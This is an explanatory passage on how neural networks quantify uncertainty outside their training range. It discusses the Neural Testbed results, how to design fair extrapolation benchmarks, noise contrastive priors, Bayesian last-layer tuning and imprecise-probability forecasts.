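It would be better to start from a prior over functions and find weights that produce it. Methods for this exist, but D'Angelo and Henning point out that these methods need a set of inputs on which to match the desired functions. For example, they match a tanh network of 3,000 units to a Gaussian process within a chosen interval. To control the band at x = 3, the user has to include inputs near 3, which means knowing in advance where the network will extrapolate.

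### Demands that seem reasonable

Even without a full prior, some requirements seem hard to reject. The most natural is that a model should not be more certain outside the data than at the data. This rules out the output-distribution network whose predicted noise shrank with distance, and the radial basis network whose uncertainty band closed up far from its centres. It doesn't determine how much uncertainty is correct, though, since s = 0, 1 and 10 all satisfy it in the straight-line example.

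The periodic kernel can violate even this requirement. Its standard deviation at x = 100 equals that at x = 5.75, so if training points are dense around 5.75 and sparse around 9, the model is more certain at 100 than at 9. That is correct if the period is known. The water example also violates the requirement, which works better as a default for cases where nobody can name a reason for confidence than as a law.

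The rule also has to apply only to model uncertainty, because true noise can be smaller outside the training range than inside, as with an instrument that is most precise at high readings. Physical limits on the outcome also limit how large the uncertainty can be. The standard deviation of a percentage, for example, can never exceed 50 points, so a ReLU band that grows without limit must eventually be too wide.

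With many input variables, it is unclear which inputs count as outside the training range. D'Angelo and Henning know of no agreed mathematical definition, and they describe problems with the obvious candidates. One candidate calls an input unfamiliar if the training distribution has low density there. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, so this definition makes the centre the most familiar point, even though almost every sample lies about 32 units away from it. A definition from information theory handles this better, but it applies to sets of points, not to single inputs.

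*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) defines interpolation using the network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. An input counts as interpolation if its features are a weighted average of the training features, with no negative weights. An input between two training points can therefore count as extrapolation, because its features may not be such an average. The definition treats gaps in the training data and the region past its edge alike, but it depends on the trained network, so two networks can classify the same input differently.

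### Averaging over many functions

On a benchmark with one true curve, the band that happens to suit that curve scores best. Averaging over many curves from a stated distribution removes this luck. Suppose a designer repeatedly draws c from N(0, 1), generates a curve and scores each model at x = 3. The straight-line model with the vanishing term then has an average negative log-likelihood of 84.7 for s = 0, 2.1 for s = 1 and 3.9 for s = 10. The model whose s matches the designer's distribution scores best, and no other Gaussian forecast could do better on average.

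*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) measures how close a method comes to exact Bayesian inference, which would be optimal with unlimited computing time. Each test problem starts with a random network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. That network generates random labels from two classes, and each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 of them. The score is the average gap between the log probabilities that the random network and the method give to new labels.

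The benchmark also scores joint predictions, which assign a probability to several labels at once. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. For a single flip, the correct forecast is 50% heads for both coins. For two flips, the probability of two heads is 25% with the fair coin and 50% with the other, because its second flip always matches its first.

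| Method | One label at a time | Ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Lower scores are better. The fifth method adds a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble, and the last, Langevin sampling, is related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. When predicting single labels, most methods scored about the same as an ordinary network. When predicting ten labels jointly, dropout, Bayes by Backprop and plain ensembles were still no better than that network, but the last two methods were much better. In a further task, every method except Langevin sampling, which needed too much computation, was used to choose repeatedly among 1,000 options and learn from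 the rewards. The losses in this task closely followed the joint scores but were not significantly related to the single-label scores.

With s = 1, the vanishing term adds a standard deviation of 2 at x = 3 and 4 at x = 5. Independent noise with those standard deviations would give the same error band. But measuring y at x = 3, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, determines c to within about 0.05 and reduces the added standard deviation at x = 5 from 4 to 0.2. With independent noise, it would stay at 4. The two cases look the same in a plot of the band, although a measurement at one point reduces the uncertainty at others only in the first case.

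The Neural Testbed draws its training and test inputs from the same distribution, so its results are not evidence about extrapolation. Its designer also still has to make a choice, but of a distribution over curves instead of a single curve. Osband and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by changing the activation function and width of the networks that generate the labels. The rankings on joint predictions hardly changed. The rankings on single labels changed more, and some pairs of very different generators gave opposite orders.

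### How to design a fair test

For a fair test of error bars at x = 3, outside the training range, the designer would publish a distribution over whole curves, including their behavior beyond the data, and draw many curves from it. Each method would train only on points between −1 and 1. Its users should know the distribution or be able to tune their settings on separate draws from it. Otherwise the test mainly measures how well each method's default settings match the designer's chosen distribution.

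If the distribution is a Gaussian process with known noise, an exact formula gives the best possible average score, and each result can be reported as its distance from that score. In the example with c from N(0, 1), the best average is 2.1. The model with s = 0 scores 82.6 points worse because it is far too confident, and the model with s = 10 scores 1.8 points worse because it is too cautious. An ordinary ranking would not show how much these losses differ.

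The designer should use more than one distribution of curves, because the ranking of methods may depend on it. There could be three, in which the curves typically continue in a straight line, level off or keep bending. A method that does well only on the first may do so just because it uses ReLU units, which make a network extrapolate in straight lines. If the ranking changes between distributions, that shows something about the priors behind the methods, and the designer should report the results for each distribution instead of averaging them.

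The dropout studies in the previous section disagreed partly because they measured the band in different places. A fair test would therefore report results separately for gaps in the training data, the region just past its edge and the region far outside it, for example at x = 1.3, 3 and 30. All the bands should include observation noise, and all the network methods should use the same architecture and several random seeds. Scoring predictions jointly at pairs of inputs outside the training range would show whether a method represents uncertainty about the curve or only adds noise.

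For images, no collection of test sets can cover everything that is not a training image. D'Angelo and Henning therefore suggest drawing random inputs, favouring those where the model is confident, and checking whether they resemble the training data. If a digit classifier is confident about pictures that look like static, its uncertainty is not a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs. However, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel would also fail this test, because it is rightly confident far from its data. The test is suitable for judging detectors, but not whether a predictive distribution is correct.

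### Setting the amount openly

The modeller has to choose the amount of uncertainty, and can do so explicitly instead of leaving it to the architecture. The simplest way is to build a model whose uncertainty returns to a stated level. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) does this for decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions and make a separate prediction in each. Outside the range of a region's data, the prediction smoothly becomes that of a Gaussian process, whose mean and variance approach their prior values further out. The prior variance therefore sets the uncertainty far from the data.

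Noise contrastive priors set the level through training. They resemble the pseudo-inputs described earlier, but the Bayesian version controls the model uncertainty instead of the predicted noise. Hafner and colleagues use these steps:

1. Take a training input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₓ, which gives a new input that often lies near or beyond the edge of the data.
2. Choose a wide Gaussian for the output there, with standard deviation σ_y. Its mean is the outcome at the original training point.
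3. Add a penalty to the usual loss, equal to the KL divergence from this chosen distribution to the network's distribution for the mean at the new input.

In the Bayesian version, only the weights of the output layer for the mean are random, so the penalty has an exact formula. Suppose the chosen standard deviation is 1 and the network's mean is right. If the network's standard deviation is 0.1, the penalty is 47.2, and if it is 10, the penalty is only 1.8. The loss penalizes overconfidence much more than excess caution. If the two distributions in the KL divergence were swapped, the penalty for a standard deviation of 0.1 would be only 1.8. Hafner and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions of the penalty in preliminary experiments.

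The noise contrastive prior was tested on a sine curve with a slight slope and noise that grew with x. Training points were available only in two bands of inputs. Each model began with 10 points and then chose more according to its own uncertainty. On unseen data, an output-distribution network finished with an average negative log-likelihood of about 130 million, and Bayes by Backprop with about 10. Adding the prior improved both results.

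On records of 700,000 flights, the prior also helped while the models were selecting a small number of training points. When Hafner and colleagues trained on all 700,000, Bayes by Backprop scored 4.38 with or without the prior. A prior for unfamiliar inputs makes little difference once the training data resemble the test data.

The results were robust to the size of the input noise σₓ, but that experiment did not vary σ_y, which plays the role of s, so it provides no evidence that the chosen level was right. The method also relies on Hafner and colleagues' explicit hypothesis that high uncertainty near the edge of the data will spread to everything further out. As with pseudo-inputs, the loss does not guarantee this, because the new inputs almost never go beyond 2.5 when the training inputs are between −1 and 1 and σₓ = 0.5.

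A Bayesian last layer offers a single adjustable number. It keeps the hidden layers fixed after training and computes the exact Gaussian posterior over the output weights, with all their correlations. The number is α, the prior variance of those weights divided by the noise variance. Fiedler and Lucia prove that the model variance, divided by the noise variance, equals the smallest value of

(sum of squared coefficients) + α · (squared remainder).

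Here the coefficients add up to 1 and combine the training features to approximate the features at the new input. The remainder is the part this combination cannot reproduce. At a training input the remainder can be zero, so α has little effect on the variance. Where no such combination matches the features, each unit of remainder adds to the variance in proportion to α.

The two-weight example has the same structure, apart from the condition on the coefficients. Its features are x and h(x), which are equal at every training input. At x = 3 they are 3 and 5, and the nearest pair of equal numbers is 4 and 4, so the squared remainder is 1² + 1² = 2. Multiplying this by the prior variance of 1 gives 2, almost all of the exact variance of 2.02. Raising α from 100 to 400 doubles the standard deviation at x = 3 and leaves the standard deviation at x = 1 unchanged, just as doubling s does.

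Since the training data barely constrain α, Fiedler and Lucia train the network and then choose the α that scores best on separate validation data. They tested this on an invented function with one input and two outputs. The table shows their scores converted to negative log-likelihoods.

| Method | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer, α from training | −0.42 | 18.14 |
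| Bayesian last layer, α from validation data | −0.41 | 1.83 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.00 | 2.30 |

Changing α made almost no difference on the training data but improved the test score by 16 points. Bayes by Backprop, which has no such adjustment for extrapolation, was better than the untuned last layer and worse than the tuned one.

For this to work, the validation data must include at least a few outcomes outside the training range, at inputs where the features are new, because points that resemble the training points would give nearly the same score for a wide range of α. These outcomes determine the scale of the band but not its shape. Suppose validation points at x = 1.5 show typical errors of 0.5. With the vanishing term used so far, this gives s = 1 and a standard deviation of 2 at x = 3. If the term were (|x| − 1)² instead, the same errors would give s = 2 and a standard deviation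 of 8 there.

When nobody can measure anything outside the training range, a forecaster can decline to name a single distribution. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) draws on imprecise probability, which represents weak knowledge by, for example, a set of distributions, and adds a discrepancy that depends on how far an input is from the training data. In the straight-line example, a forecaster who believes only that s is between 0 and 10 would report that the standard deviation at x = 3 is between 0.15 and 20. That is a weaker claim than any single band, but the forecaster still has to justify the upper limit of 10 and the rate at which the range grows with distance.
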